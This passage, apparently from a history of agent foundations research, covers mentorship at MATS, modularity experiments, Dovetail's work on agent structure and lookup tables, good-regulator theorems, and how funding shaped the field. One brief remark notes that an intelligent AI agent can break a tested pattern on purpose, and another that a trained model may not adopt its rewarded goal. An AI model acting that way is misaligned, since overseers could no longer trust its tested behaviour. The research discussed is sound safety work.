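Fellows also presented plans for Wentworth to criticise. *Principles for Alignment/Agency Projects* (2022), which he wrote during a summer of training people, collects the advice he kept repeating. His main complaint was that people look for clever ways around the hard parts of alignment. The most common was to leave them to a future AI, and the third most common was to go into field-building and hope somebody else would solve them.

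His other advice was more practical. Researchers should start a project from an intuitive story, then spend most of their effort finding the right formal version of it, as he had tried to do with abstraction. They should examine the inside of a system as well as its behaviour, and they should not assume which parts of a network carry the concepts. For example, a method that looks only at connections between neurons will miss a concept that the network stores as a pattern across many neurons.

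One project then under way, on why trained networks might divide into modules, is an example of how this worked and of how easily an intuitive explanation can go wrong. The explanation was that a module with a narrow connection to the rest of the network can change a great deal inside without changing what the network does. A modular network should therefore have many neighbouring parameter settings that work equally well, and training should find such a broad region more easily than a narrow one.

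Steven Byrnes, another alignment researcher, pointed out in the comments that the same is true if the whole network is a single module. To see the problem, suppose a network has $n$ parameters and getting the right output uses up $k$ of its degrees of freedom, leaving $n-k$. If the network consists of two modules and the signal between them also has to be right, that uses up another $j$ and leaves only $n-k-j$, so by this count modularity makes the region narrower.

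Wentworth said he was not convinced by the explanation either. Lucius Bushnaq, who knew the mathematics behind the project, preferred a different one. He argued that modules pass on only a summary of what happens inside them, and that a network needs less fine-tuning if it discards information about its input. He later added that the breadth of the region depends on the number and size of the network's independent features. The project's first explanation had failed, but the attempt to repair it brought the project back to abstraction.

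Adam Shimi, whose year of alignment research the LTFF had funded, worried about a different failure, that people can become so attached to a neat formal definition that they stop seeing what it leaves out. Wentworth answered that if no right definition exists, the concept was usually already confused. Shimi's warning still seems fair for definitions of agency that imitate earlier ones, but it is hard to apply in advance, because nobody knows what a definition leaves out until someone finds a case it doesn't fit.

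### Fellows' projects

Thomas Larsen was in Wentworth's stream in summer 2022. With Jeremy Gillen and a fellow who posts as JamesH, he proposed a project on a basic question in agent foundations, how to tell mathematically whether something is an agent. LessWrong's *MATS Program* page lists it as "Project proposal: Testing the IBP definition of agent". IBP is infra-Bayesian physicalism, Vanessa Kosoy's theory of how an agent fits into a physical world. The proposal drew little attention on the forum, and the page's most prominent entries include no later post with results.

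*A Toy Model of Universality*, a project from outside Wentworth's stream, produced a much clearer result about abstraction. In this paper, which MATS lists among its fellows' research, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda studied whether separate networks learn the same things. They trained small networks to combine the elements of various mathematical groups, then examined how the networks did this internally.

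Clock arithmetic is a simple example of such a group. Six hours after 7 o'clock it is 1 o'clock. A network can calculate this by turning each hour into a rotation of 30 degrees. Seven hours is 210 degrees and 6 hours is 180, for a total of 390, which is the same as 30, or 1 o'clock. But it could also use 150 degrees for each hour. The total is then 1,950 degrees, which is the same as 150, or 1 o'clock again. Both methods give the right answer for any hours added together.

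The networks consistently used this general kind of method, and differed only in which versions of it they learned and in what order. The shared method is encouraging for the natural abstraction hypothesis, although the differences in detail are discouraging. This is also only a toy case. Several sets of rotations work equally well for a clock, whereas Wentworth's hypothesis is about the physical world, which may favour some summaries over others.

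### Where the fellows went

Larsen said that before MATS he studied infra-Bayesianism on his own because he liked mathematics, and had no view on which parts of alignment mattered. He thought he learned more than three times as fast in the programme. After Wentworth's stream he joined Soares's, then continued that work at MIRI. He left to found the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy organisation, and now works at the AI Futures Project, which makes forecasts about AI. MATS lists him as a guest manager at the LTFF, which had earlier funded Wentworth.

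Matthew Farr's work was more theoretical. In summer 2024 he worked under Sahil K, formerly of MIRI, and Sophie Libkind of the Topos Institute. According to his MATS profile, he is still developing that research, which concerns risks that do not depend on the particular material or machinery an AI system runs on, and what those risks mean for interpretability.

These are two careers out of more than 527, and nobody has published a count of how many fellows from the theory streams kept working on foundational questions. The surveys do not help much. A 2024 survey drew responses from 72 people, or 46% of the first four cohorts. MATS received 123 responses in 2025, but it broke down the results by cohort rather than by stream, starting with summer 2023. The breakdown therefore omits Wentworth's first two groups, and only 10 people represent the cohort that included his third. People who are doing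 well are also more likely to respond.

Shallow Review estimated that one to ten people work full-time on abstraction, including Wentworth, Lorell and Eisenstat, so at most about seven former MATS fellows do. More may have stayed in other parts of agent foundations, or work on abstraction part-time. MATS says that 75% of its pre-2026 alumni work in alignment, transparency and security, but that figure would also include someone who moved from selection theorems to testing language models.

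### The theory track in 2026

Wentworth was no longer a mentor by winter 2023–24, but Kosoy still was. In 2026, the most traditional agent foundations stream was led by Abram Demski, who had lost his job at MIRI two years earlier. It focuses on when people can justifiably trust an AI system.

Demski argues on MATS's *Abram Demski* page that a safety technique is only as good as the argument that it is safe. Researchers can't prove safety without assumptions, but they can keep track of the ones they make. Tests alone are a poor basis because an intelligent agent can break a pattern that has held reliably so far, often on purpose. He starts with what looks like the easiest case, an agent deciding whether to trust itself, and finds even that difficult.

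Fellows need to know how to read and write proofs, and to know some probability and utility theory. Demski also prefers people who know updateless decision theory, in which an agent follows the policy it would have chosen before learning anything. He describes a fellow's suitability as roughly philosophical skill multiplied by mathematical skill, so being weak at either lowers it a lot. Each fellow gets an hour a week alone with him and a two-hour group meeting, and settles on a topic by about the second week.

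This mixture of decision theory and trust between agents is recognisably MIRI's old programme. A newcomer who wanted to study the foundations of agency in 2026 could therefore end up working on questions closer to MIRI's in 2014 than to those Wentworth taught in 2022.

Among the other streams in MATS's autumn 2026 theory track, one covered how agents model, threaten and merge with each other, which touches on Wentworth's old question of whether a committee becomes a single agent. Others covered the moral status of AI systems, mathematical explanations of neural networks, and ways for an AI system to prove that its answers are correct. No stream offered natural latents or selection theorems by name.

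Fellows could still work on abstraction in a stream led by Paul Riechers and Adam Shai. They study networks that learn to predict the next word or symbol, and have found that these networks represent "belief states" internally. A belief state is the set of probabilities that an ideal observer would assign to the possible hidden conditions of the world after seeing everything so far. With three possible conditions, each belief state is a point in a triangle, and the researchers look for the same arrangement of points in the network's activity. They also report that networks split their world into parts and discover abstractions, and they invited fellows to extend this work.

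Belief states partly resemble natural latents. Once the belief state is known, the past gives no further help in predicting the future, so the belief state satisfies the mediation condition for the past and the future. But redundancy generally fails, because an observer who saw only the future usually could not work out the earlier belief state. Riechers and Shai's fellows were studying abstraction in real networks, as Wentworth had hoped people would, but they used a different definition of what to look for.

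## Research camps, fellowships and small groups

Most of the people who took up Wentworth's 2021 invitation to prove selection theorems worked in programmes smaller than MATS, often part-time.

### The modularity project

The first group formed at AI Safety Camp, a three-month online programme in which teams work on projects chosen in advance. In 2022 Wentworth mentored Callum McDougall, Lucius Bushnaq and a researcher who posts as Avery there. They wanted to know why selection sometimes produces systems made of separate parts. Humans evolved a separate heart and liver, but when programmers evolve small neural networks by mutation and selection, they usually get networks in which everything connects to everything else.

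The team hoped for a theorem that would specify when modules arise in any selected system. If an AI system kept its goals in a separate module, people might be able to find and change them.

A leading explanation for modularity in biology was that modules help when an organism's surroundings change one piece at a time. If the climate changes but the terrain doesn't, an animal with a separate system for regulating heat has to adapt only that system. The team turned this into a rough calculation. If a module contains a tenth of a network's parameters, and only that module has to change, the search for a new solution covers a tenth as many dimensions.

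Kashtan and Alon had published evidence for this explanation in 2005. They evolved tiny networks to recognise patterns in the left and right halves of an eight-pixel grid. One goal was to detect a left pattern *and* a right pattern, and the other was to detect a left pattern *or* a right one. Networks that evolved with a single goal were tangled. When the goal switched every few training cycles, the networks developed a module for each half and a small final part that combined the two answers. Only the final part had to change at each switch.

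The camp team could not reproduce Kashtan and Alon's result. Its networks stayed tangled whether or not the goal changed, and adjusting the mutation rate, the selection strategy and the population size made no difference. The team used a simpler rule than the original for choosing which networks reproduced, but if the effect was as general as Kashtan and Alon suggested, it should have appeared despite this small change.

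The team used a 2013 paper to work out what might have gone wrong. The paper's experiment used the same grid and a fixed goal but limited the number of connections, and this did produce modular networks. When the goal changed once, the modular networks adapted faster than the non-modular ones. The team concluded that switching repeatedly between the same two goals might select for a non-modular network fine-tuned for that switch, and that modules should be more useful when each change is new. It therefore proposed an experiment in which the goals always share the same subtasks but no goal appears twice. The team also considered that its version of evolution might simply have been unable to find the modular solutions.

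The researchers had trouble defining a module, too. A standard measure compares the number of connections within a network's groups of neurons with the number expected by chance. But two connections can cancel each other out, so counting them can overstate how much the groups communicate. Mutual information can also overstate it, because two parts that never communicate will share a lot of information if each retains enough detail to reconstruct the input.

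A reader also pointed out a flaw in the team's definition of modular goals. The team called a change of goal modular if some network could adapt to it by changing only one part. But a large network may need only 10% of its parameters to perform its task. Any change of goal would then count as modular, because the network could adapt by changing only that 10%. The team accepted the objection.

The Centre for Effective Altruism paid for the work to continue after the camp, according to the team's collection of posts, also called *Selection Theorems*. By then only one member was writing code for experiments, so the team had more theories than it could test. It published a list of ten experiments and asked readers to run them. The last post in the collection addresses a narrower question than when selection produces modules. It concerns how a network's features affect the breadth of the region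 of good solutions around it, a topic Bushnaq had also discussed with Wentworth and Steven Byrnes.

### Behaviour and structure

Alex Altair, an independent researcher who had been a MIRI fellow and a MATS scholar, led another camp team in early 2024. He now leads Dovetail, a small research group that grew out of that work. Its central question is whether a system that reliably behaves like an agent must have the internal structure of one. Dovetail's *Agent structure problem* traces the question within agent foundations to a short 2019 post by Scott Garrabrant. Wentworth made the question better known and offered a bounty for progress.

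Altair (2024), in *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem*, describes agent-like behaviour as pushing the future towards a specific target. A system that can do this in many different environments seems to need an internal model of the world, a way of planning, and some representation of what it values. The variety matters because a system that only has to get out of simple mazes can always follow the left-hand wall, which needs no model or plan.

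An answer would be useful because agents can be dangerous in situations where nobody has tested them. If researchers knew that training for a certain kind of performance tends to produce agents, they could avoid that kind of training, even if the systems behaved well in every test.

The obvious counterexample is a giant lookup table, which lists an action for every sequence of observations the system might receive. In principle, someone could build one by running an excellent agent in every situation and recording its actions. The table would perform as well as the agent, but it would contain no model of the world and do no planning.

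Such a table would be enormous: with two possible observations at each step, covering 100 steps takes more than $10^{30}$ rows. Altair therefore proposed considering only systems whose complete description is shorter than some limit. A system that matches the table's performance within that limit must compress the table in some way, and its structure is the way it does this. The limit has to be high enough to allow at least one real agent, since a ten-line program can't do much.

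Altair's ideal theorem would take an AI model's size, how long it had run and how well it had performed, and give the minimum amount of agent structure it must have. He had not defined that amount, so he did not yet have a conjecture. He said a disproof would be as exciting as a proof. A comment under Wentworth's *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem* (2022) sets a higher standard for disproof than a single counterexample, which might only reveal a missing condition. A real disproof would have to show that nothing much like the claim is true. This standard protects a vague idea from easy refutations, but it also makes the idea hard to refute at all.

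### Two ways to exclude a lookup table

Alfred Harwood, who was on the 2024 camp team and now leads Dovetail with Altair, worked out the size limit for a simple case in *Ruling Out Lookup Tables* (2025). In this case, a sealed box takes in strings and returns the right answers. Harwood wanted to know when an observer who knows the length of the program inside can be sure that it is not just a lookup table.

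Suppose a table has $n$ entries, counting both inputs and outputs, and the $i$th distinct string appears $w_i$ times. The most efficient code gives short names to common strings. The table's length in bits is then at least

$$L = \sum_i w_i \log_2 \frac{n}{w_i}.$$

If no string repeats, this is $n \log_2 n$. For example, 1,000 tests have 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, so a table needs at least $2{,}000 \times \log_2 2{,}000$, or about 22,000 bits. A shorter program that passes all 1,000 tests is not a lookup table.

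A program that squares the last digit of a number might calculate that digit, then look up its square in a table with ten rows. Harwood counted this as really computing the function, despite the table, because the first step captures something important about the function. One commenter thought this missed the point, since almost all real programs mix calculation with tables, and the particular algorithm matters much more than whether it is a table. Harwood called the result a "very weak" selection theorem.

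Winter Cross, a Dovetail fellow in the winter of 2025–26, ruled out lookup tables without limiting their size. Cross's *Robust Finite Policies are Nontrivially Structured* considers a world that keeps growing, with new starting points and goals at every stage, and how fast a system's total score grows with it. Any finite table eventually has no rows for the new situations and can only return a default action, so in the long run its score grows no faster than that of a system that always takes that action. A system whose score grows faster than that of every system that always takes the same action therefore can't be a finite lookup table.

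Cross also assumed that the system is a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of internal states that reads its input one symbol at a time. If the system is not a lookup table, it must take each of at least two actions for infinitely many inputs. A machine with finitely many states can handle infinitely many inputs only by revisiting states, so such a system must contain at least two different loops.

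This proves that good performance requires a particular internal feature, the kind of result Altair wanted. But the feature is very common, even in machines nobody would call agents. For example, a machine that takes one action when its input ends in 0 and another when it ends in 1 has both loops. Cross acknowledged that the result was far from agent structure, and suggested that stronger assumptions about the environment might force a system to have something like a world model.

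### The Good Regulator Theorem

Conant and Ashby (1970) seem to have proved this already in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, which studies how one thing controls another. In their setup, a system is in some random state $S$, a regulator responds with an action $R$, and together they determine an outcome $Z = \psi(R, S)$. For a thermostat, $S$ could be the outside temperature, $R$ the heating or cooling, and $Z$ the room temperature.

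Conant and Ashby called a regulator optimal if it minimizes the entropy of the outcome $Z$, making the outcome as predictable as possible. They also wanted the simplest such regulator, without any randomness that makes no difference to the outcome. They proved that for such a regulator, $R$ is a function of $S$, so it always responds to the same state with the same action.

The proof is short. Suppose the system has three equally likely states. In two of them the regulator always produces outcome A, but in the third it tosses a coin between an action that leads to A and one that leads to B. The probability of A is then 5/6 and of B 1/6, which gives an entropy of about 0.65 bits. If the regulator always takes the action that leads to A in the third state, A is certain and the entropy falls to zero.

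The same argument works in general, because moving probability from a less likely outcome to a more likely one always lowers the entropy. An optimal regulator therefore never randomises between actions with different outcomes. Randomising between actions with the same outcome is unnecessary, so the simplest regulator doesn't do that either.

Conant and Ashby drew much bigger conclusions from this. They wrote that anyone designing a regulator now had to make a model, which had previously been optional. They also argued that the brain must model its environment to be a successful and efficient regulator for survival, and that this could be the basis of a "theoretical neurology".

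Harwood explained the problem with this reading in *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* (2024). A function can give the same output for every input. For example, someone who keeps a storm shutter closed all year protects the window in any weather. The shutter's position is mathematically a function of the weather, so it satisfies the theorem, but nobody could learn anything about the weather from it. The definition of a good regulator is also broad enough to include a thermostat that reliably heats a room to 350°F (177°C), because the result is perfectly predictable.

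Wentworth's *Fixing the Good Regulator Theorem* (2021) had tried to repair the theorem several months before his general call for selection theorems. In one of his versions, the regulator sees only some information $X$ about the system and tries to get the best outcome on average. Wentworth proved that the best regulator, again assuming no needless randomness, takes the same action for any two observations that imply the same probabilities for $S$. It behaves as if it calculated $P[S \mid X]$ and ignored everything else about $X$.

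He was not sure that this also held for a regulator that minimises entropy. Such a regulator can't treat each observation separately, because several outcomes that are predictable on their own can be unpredictable when combined. Harwood proved in *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* that it does.

This is closer to what people usually mean by a model. But Harwood stressed that all these versions concern only what a regulator does, not its internal structure. A lookup table with one row for each observation could satisfy them, so they don't answer Altair's question.

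One reader also doubted that the theorem had much to do with regulation, because time plays no part in it and the regulator never measures the outcome it is supposed to control. A thermostat keeps a room at the right temperature by measuring it, without modelling anything. Harwood replied that the setup was a toy model, which interested him because making outcomes more predictable is often a necessary part of achieving a goal, but the reader still thought the theorem was "pretty useless, period".

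Researchers outside Dovetail have looked for better versions of the good regulator theorem. In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (2025), Virgo, Biehl and colleagues note that artificial life research has produced many systems that perform tasks apparently without a model, and they develop the theorem's intuition differently. *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) uses the length of computer programs instead of probabilities. Its main result is that a regulator that makes its world's output much simpler very likely has information in common with that world. The chance that they share little falls exponentially as the simplification grows.

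### Finding a world model by asking an agent to choose

Dovetail's fellows have recently built on a theorem about agents that can pursue many different goals. Richens and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that anyone can reconstruct an approximate model of such an agent's environment just by giving the agent goals and watching what it does.

For example, suppose that pressing a button opens a door with probability 0.7. A researcher doesn't know this number but can question a capable agent. She tells the agent that it will press the button 100 times, and that it will succeed if it steps left first and the door opens at most $k$ times, or if it steps right first and the door opens more than $k$ times.

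When $k$ is 50, the agent should step right, and when $k$ is 90, it should step left. The best choice changes at $k = 70$, so the researcher can estimate the probability as 70/100. She can repeat this for every action in every state until she has a model of the whole environment.

The original proof assumed that the agent never acts at random and can see the complete state of its environment. Santiago Cifuentes, another fellow from the winter of 2025–26, removed both assumptions. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) explains that randomness might have let an agent avoid learning about its environment, much as some randomised algorithms solve a problem with less mathematical insight than the best deterministic ones need.

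Randomness doesn't help the agent much. The researcher can look at which first step is more probable, and this is informative as long as the agent's chance of success is always more than half the best possible. If it is always at least three-quarters of the best possible, then by Cifuentes's bound the researcher's estimate for the door will be off by at most about 0.085 with 100 presses, and 0.007 with 10,000.

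Cifuentes also showed that the agent doesn't have to be quite so general. The original theorem requires it to be good at every goal up to a certain length, and the number of these goals grows doubly exponentially with the length. Cifuentes's version requires it to be good only at goals built from two sub-goals, though the number of these goals still grows exponentially.

Richens and colleagues conclude that training a very general agent is at least as hard as learning an accurate model of its world. They add that their theorem shows that the agent's choices encode the model, but not how the agent uses it. The researcher in the example never looks inside the agent, so a giant lookup table with the right answers would also pass her test. The theorem is therefore good evidence that capable agents must have information about their world, but it doesn't show that this information forms a separate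 part that someone could find and inspect. Showing that would require combining the theorem with a limit on size or some other assumption about structure, like the ones Harwood and Cross used.

### Dovetail's fellowships

Altair's camp team spent most of its three months learning the background. Altair decided to try again with paid researchers and got $60,000 from the LTFF. He offered $25 an hour for 20 hours a week over three months in his 2024 advertisement, *Work with me on agent foundations*, which he thought was similar to a graduate student's pay. MATS had paid $30 an hour the previous winter.

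According to *Report & retrospective on the Dovetail fellowship* (Altair, 2025), Altair accepted three of 14 applicants, who joined a member of his camp team. By mid-February 2025 he had spent about $24,000 on roughly 1,000 hours of research. The four fellows had written four explanations of existing work, two posts with original results that he called small, and two opinion pieces. They had written no papers because Altair didn't think they had any results worth one yet.

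Preparing people for research had again taken about three months, the whole length of the fellowship, and he extended it by four months. He had also let everyone choose their own project, though he later thought some of them would have been just as happy working together. He couldn't keep up with four technical projects at once, and noted that he had not produced a result of his own in three years of research.

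The group still accounts for much of the recent writing on the subject. LessWrong's topic page, *Selection Theorems*, displays 20 posts from 2021 to 2026, and Altair's fellows wrote all five posts dated between December 2024 and April 2025. Four of the five explain other people's theorems. This is useful because the original papers can be very hard to read, as Conant and Ashby's is, but it is not what Wentworth had asked for in 2021. The results by Cross and Cifuentes came from a later group of fellows.

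By then, Dovetail had a grant from Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a public funder of speculative research. The 2025 Dovetail fellowship lasted ten weeks, paid at a rate of £36,000 a year, and could be extended to a full year. In 2026 Dovetail raised the rate to £62,400 and again looked for about four to six people. The grant required them all to live in the UK and finish by mid-August. Dovetail estimated that newcomers need about six weeks to understand the research problems, which leaves about four weeks to work on them.

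The group also works on abstraction. The projects it offered in 2025 included an unsolved problem about natural latents posed by Wentworth and Lorell. Robert Adragna, a fellow that winter, studied what it would take to test the natural abstraction hypothesis, and whether similarities between separately trained networks count as evidence for it.

Fellows don't have to believe the hypothesis. *Abstractions are not Natural*, the 2024 critique of Wentworth's agenda, came out of Altair's first fellowship. Dovetail lists the post in *Our Writings* and summarizes its argument that when minds arrive at the same abstractions, it is almost entirely because the minds are similar. If so, an AI with a very different design could understand the world well and still share few concepts with humans.

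At least two members of the 2024 camp team stayed in the field. Harwood went on to lead Dovetail's fellowships with Altair. Einar Urdshals, who had a doctorate in theoretical physics, moved toward more experimental work. ERA's *Our Fellows* lists his later project as using singular learning theory to analyze small transformers, the type of network behind language models.

### PIBBSS, Iliad and the case for recruiting professors

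Altair knew that AI Safety Camp and another programme, PIBBSS, had produced papers from projects of similar size. He thought this was mostly because those projects involved experiments. A team can train a small model and analyse the results within three months, and often has something to publish even if its prediction was wrong. Theorists who fail to prove a theorem in that time usually have much less to show.

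PIBBSS (Principles of Intelligent Behavior in Biological and Social Systems), now called Principles of Intelligence, brings researchers from biology, physics and the social sciences into AI safety. Its fellows look for parallels between natural and artificial intelligence. The Cooperative AI Foundation supports one track of the fellowship, on the risks that arise when many AI systems interact.

The Cooperative AI Foundation's *A Look At Our Recent Partnerships To Support Early-Career Researchers* (2025) describes a project from that track by Aron Vallinder, mentored by Edward Hughes. Vallinder studied cultural evolution among language-model agents to find the conditions under which stable norms of cooperation evolve. The agents played economic games such as public goods games, in which everyone benefits from a shared fund but each player is tempted to let the others pay for it. This is close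 to Wentworth's question about what selection produces, but it concerns the norms that survive in a group, and Vallinder studied it experimentally.

Iliad focuses on mathematical research and runs conferences and fellowships. Like PIBBSS, it can reach people who already have years of training in another subject, whereas most of the programmes described so far were designed for people early in their careers.

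In *What's next for the field of Agent Foundations?*, Ammann, Gietelink Oldenziel and MacDermott (2023) discussed how to attract more of these experienced researchers. All three wanted the field to pursue a wide range of approaches, because nobody knew which would work. Gietelink Oldenziel thought that much scientific progress comes from small groups that build very specific knowledge over many years, and that outsiders often can't tell which groups are doing well. He estimated that at least 90% of academic science is predictably irrelevant or otherwise bad. He therefore wanted funders to behave like venture capitalists, who expect most of their investments to fail.

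They asked themselves what they would do with two capable employees and $500,000. Their most concrete idea was "reverse MATS", which would send young people who knew the alignment literature to work as assistants to established academics in fields such as information theory or complexity science. Assistant and professor would look for a connection between the professor's expertise and alignment, which might grow into a new research agenda.

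The assistant could save the professor from elementary mistakes. For instance, people in alignment often discuss the fact that a trained model need not adopt the goal its training rewarded. Even a distinguished newcomer could easily miss this and build a whole research programme on the opposite assumption.

The participants also thought that senior academics would probably not apply to such a programme, so someone would have to approach them individually or meet them at workshops. They saw no good introduction to give these academics, at least none that looked respectable enough to justify a project with. Money alone would not persuade the academics, who would need to see an interesting problem that their own methods could solve. One participant liked the general direction but doubted that it should centre on junior assistants, and put more weight on showing experienced researchers how their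 expertise applies to alignment. Another agreed, and suggested that a network where these senior newcomers could meet each other might help just as much.

The three also worried that academics might become absorbed in puzzles about agency and lose sight of the risks from AI. Two readers disagreed in the comments. One thought the field needed more people who were simply puzzled by agency, because nobody yet knew what the basic concepts were. This reader argued that starting from a specific alignment problem could make everyone think alike and miss surprising facts about agents, and pointed out that Darwin, Faraday and Shannon had all begun with open-ended exploration.

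The other reader compared agent foundations to climate science. Most climate scientists probably chose their field to limit the harm from climate change, but their daily work is to understand the climate. It would be strange for a journal to reject their papers for not showing how to reduce emissions. This reader thought researchers should likewise choose their questions with alignment in mind, and then study agents for their own sake.

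## Did funding and training decide which questions became central?

A small group of people paid for agent foundations research and taught it, and they gave Wentworth a good deal of help. Perhaps abstraction became central because they chose it. That claim needs three premises:

- Funders and mentors favoured abstraction over the other theoretical work on offer.
- As a result, abstraction got more support than its rivals.
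- The support changed what people worked on, instead of following choices they had already made.

The LTFF also funded other theorists in 2019 and 2020 and explained its reasons in its reports. Comparing those grants with Wentworth's provides a rough test of the premises, though the sample is very small.

### The other theorists

| Recipient | Date | Amount | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel | August 2019 | $30,000 | Self-reference |
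| Alexander Siegenfeld | August 2019 | $20,000 | Complex systems at several scales |
| John Wentworth | November 2019 | $30,000 | Abstraction |
| Daniel Demski | November 2019 | $30,000 | Foundations of decision theory |
| Vanessa Kosoy | November 2020 | $100,000 | Learning-theoretic alignment |

Gietelink Oldenziel's subject came directly from MIRI's old programme, and he planned to use category theory and related mathematics. According to the Long-Term Future Fund's *August 2019* (2019), fund manager Alex Zhu thought this could advance MIRI's agenda. MIRI had already offered Gietelink Oldenziel an internship, and he would keep reporting to its researchers for the year and a half Zhu expected the money to last.

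Siegenfeld, a doctoral student in physics at MIT, wanted better mathematics for models that describe a system at several levels at once, a topic close to abstraction. His grant came three months before Wentworth's. Zhu, who disclosed that he and Siegenfeld were friends, recommended the grant with support from MIRI researcher Tsvi Benson-Tilsen.

In her learning-theoretic agenda, Kosoy instead starts by asking what an agent with limited computing power can learn about its world. She hopes eventually to prove that a method of aligning AI works under clearly stated assumptions. Her grant was larger than Wentworth's first two combined, which totaled $65,000.

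The five grants total $210,000. Wentworth and Siegenfeld received $50,000 (24%), so most of the fund's theory money did not go to abstraction. In the Long-Term Future Fund's *November 2020* (2020), Habryka, one of the fund's managers, wrote that he was more excited about Kosoy's grant, which was not for work on abstraction, than about any other in the round. He had not had the chance to understand her agenda fully and relied on references from MIRI, Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and independent researchers, almost all of whom thought her approach worth pursuing.

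Habryka had also explained in 2019 why he could do little to steer research. He mostly had to choose from the people who applied, and he often had ideas for projects he would have preferred to the ones he funded. He also wasn't sure he wanted applicants to optimise for his tastes. The LTFF could still have influenced research by rejecting applications, but among the theorists it accepted in these rounds, there is no sign that it favoured those working on abstraction.

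### What became of their work

Demski, who is not the Abram Demski of MIRI, planned to spend his first few months on a joint paper that grew out of discussions at MIRI's 2018 summer programme and had the working title "Helpful Foundations". No finished version seems to be public, so this grant looks like the least productive of the five, although the question behind it persisted.

The paper concerned an agent that does not know which of several possible worlds it is in. Demski and his collaborators assumed that the agent has preferences over its actions in each world, and represented these as utilities. They then planned to use the complete class theorem, which Abram Demski had explained on LessWrong in *Complete Class* (2018). Roughly, suppose that no other policy, and no random mixture of policies, does at least as well as policy $a$ in every world and better in some. Then there are weights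 $p_i \ge 0$, adding up to 1, for which $a$ maximises

$$\sum_i p_i \, u_i(a),$$

where $u_i(a)$ is the utility of $a$ in world $i$. The weights work just like probabilities, so the agent acts as if it had beliefs about which world it is in.

For example, suppose a hiker values a heavy coat at 8 if it rains and 4 if it doesn't, a T-shirt at 0 and 10, and a light jacket at 5 and 8. A hiker who takes the jacket acts as if the chance of rain were between 2/7 and 4/7. The T-shirt is better on average below that range, and the coat is better above it. If the jacket were worth only 3 and 5, it wouldn't be the best choice whatever the chance of rain, because tossing a coin between the coat and the T-shirt averages 4 in rain and 7 otherwise.

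Demski told Habryka that this theorem might be strong enough to let the group drop one or more of the usual axioms of utility theory. That would have been a new coherence theorem, the kind of result that Wentworth's selection theorems build on. The same mathematics applies to groups of people if one replaces the possible worlds with individuals. The weights then determine how much each person's utility counts, and the pizza-sharing committee from Wentworth's work on subagents becomes a special case. So "decision theory" and "the shift to abstraction" are less separate than they appear from the grant titles, and work on selection theorems continued to address part of Demski's question.

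Gietelink Oldenziel stayed in the field but stopped working on self-reference. He helped run the ILIAD conference for mathematical alignment research and moved towards studying how a network's internal structure develops during training. Richard Ngo, to whom the LTFF had promised up to $150,000 for a doctorate in 2020, later gave him a personal grant. In a post about his own giving in *ricraz's Shortform*, Ngo said he was still excited about that grant. He had become more sceptical of conferences in general, but less so of those on agent foundations.

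Kosoy continued in the same direction and built an organisation around it, the Computational Rational Agents Laboratory. *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, her request on the funding website Manifund for money to hire a third researcher, raised nothing. But her agenda has had more formal support than most. MATS gave it a stream, and *ALTER (Affiliate Learning-Theoretic Employment and Resources) Project* describes a charity project that exists to help researchers who pursue it. By one estimate, about three people now work on it full-time.

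Kosoy's case is the hardest to reconcile with the idea that support makes a question central. She received a larger early grant than Wentworth, had equally good references, and held a place in the same training programme for longer. Her agenda survived but did not become central to the field.

### When abstraction pulled ahead

Abstraction eventually got more money, starting with the LTFF's two large grants to Wentworth in 2022 and 2024. In the SFF's 2025 round, Wentworth, David Lorell and Sam Eisenstat received $1.08 million of the $1.67 million that went to agent foundations, while Kosoy's laboratory received $140,000. More than half of that $1.08 million went to Eisenstat for his research in general, so the share that paid for work on concepts could be much smaller.

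The timing suggests that this money didn't cause the shift to abstraction. By the end of 2021, Wentworth had received $115,000 through the LTFF's managers over two years, only slightly more than Kosoy's single grant. By then, Scott Garrabrant was already describing agent foundations as a field that had moved from reflection to abstraction. The grants that clearly set Wentworth apart came later, and managers probably made them because he had become prominent. Those grants may well have helped keep abstraction central.

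The grant recipients had also chosen their subjects before they were funded. Wentworth had spent about a year without a grant before he received the first $30,000, and he was already posting about abstraction. Demski's paper was under way, and Kosoy had been writing about alignment for years. The money gave them time, but there is no evidence that any of them changed a proposal to please the fund. Gietelink Oldenziel later moved away from the subject the fund had paid for.

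Funding and training did change what people worked on when they joined someone else's agenda, as Wentworth's apprentice and the fellows in his MATS stream did. The third premise would be well supported if those people had stayed. But few people now work on abstraction full-time, and Wentworth's invitation to prove selection theorems drew little response outside a few small groups.

### Garrabrant's explanation

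Garrabrant's description of the field came from an exchange with Wentworth in the comments under *The Plan*. Wentworth had complained that MIRI's research was not aimed at agency in general, and Garrabrant, who led that research, disagreed. He divided MIRI's history into three eras, led by Eliezer Yudkowsky until 2013, by Benya Fallenstein from 2014 to 2016 and by himself from 2017. The researchers changed almost completely from one era to the next, but he thought all three groups, and Wentworth too, had been pursuing roughly the same thing. He thought this was because agency is a natural topic on which different inquirers converge, rather than because each group had simply learned it from the one before.

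Garrabrant said that agent foundations was more about reflection in 2014, then turned to embeddedness (how an agent can be part of the world it models), and then to abstraction. He said that both he and Wentworth now paid more attention to abstraction than *Embedded Agency* does. If his account is right, abstraction didn't need a funder's backing to become a central question. MIRI employed him, so the LTFF's grants to individuals can't have directly pushed him toward abstraction.

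Garrabrant saw MIRI's early preference for agents made of formal proofs as evidence for this account, even though real agents are nothing like that. He reasoned that anyone interested in one particular kind of agent would have rejected proof systems as too different from it. MIRI used them because it could prove more about them than about other agents, and it hoped to learn what all agents have in common by comparing several kinds.

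Wentworth accepted that MIRI's researchers had a general theory in mind, but he denied that working it out had been their main objective for most of MIRI's history. He went through the work piece by piece:

- Yudkowsky's early essays were mostly about how people can think better.
- The tiling agents would probably not apply well to *E. coli*, so they could only be a step towards a general theory.
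- Logical induction, MIRI's theory of how to assign probabilities to mathematical statements, probably would apply to a bacterium, but would say little about it that older coherence theorems don't.
- *Embedded Agency* came closest, but by Garrabrant's own account he had started from MIRI's existing research and looked for the reason behind it. He had not started from all the agent-like systems he could think of.

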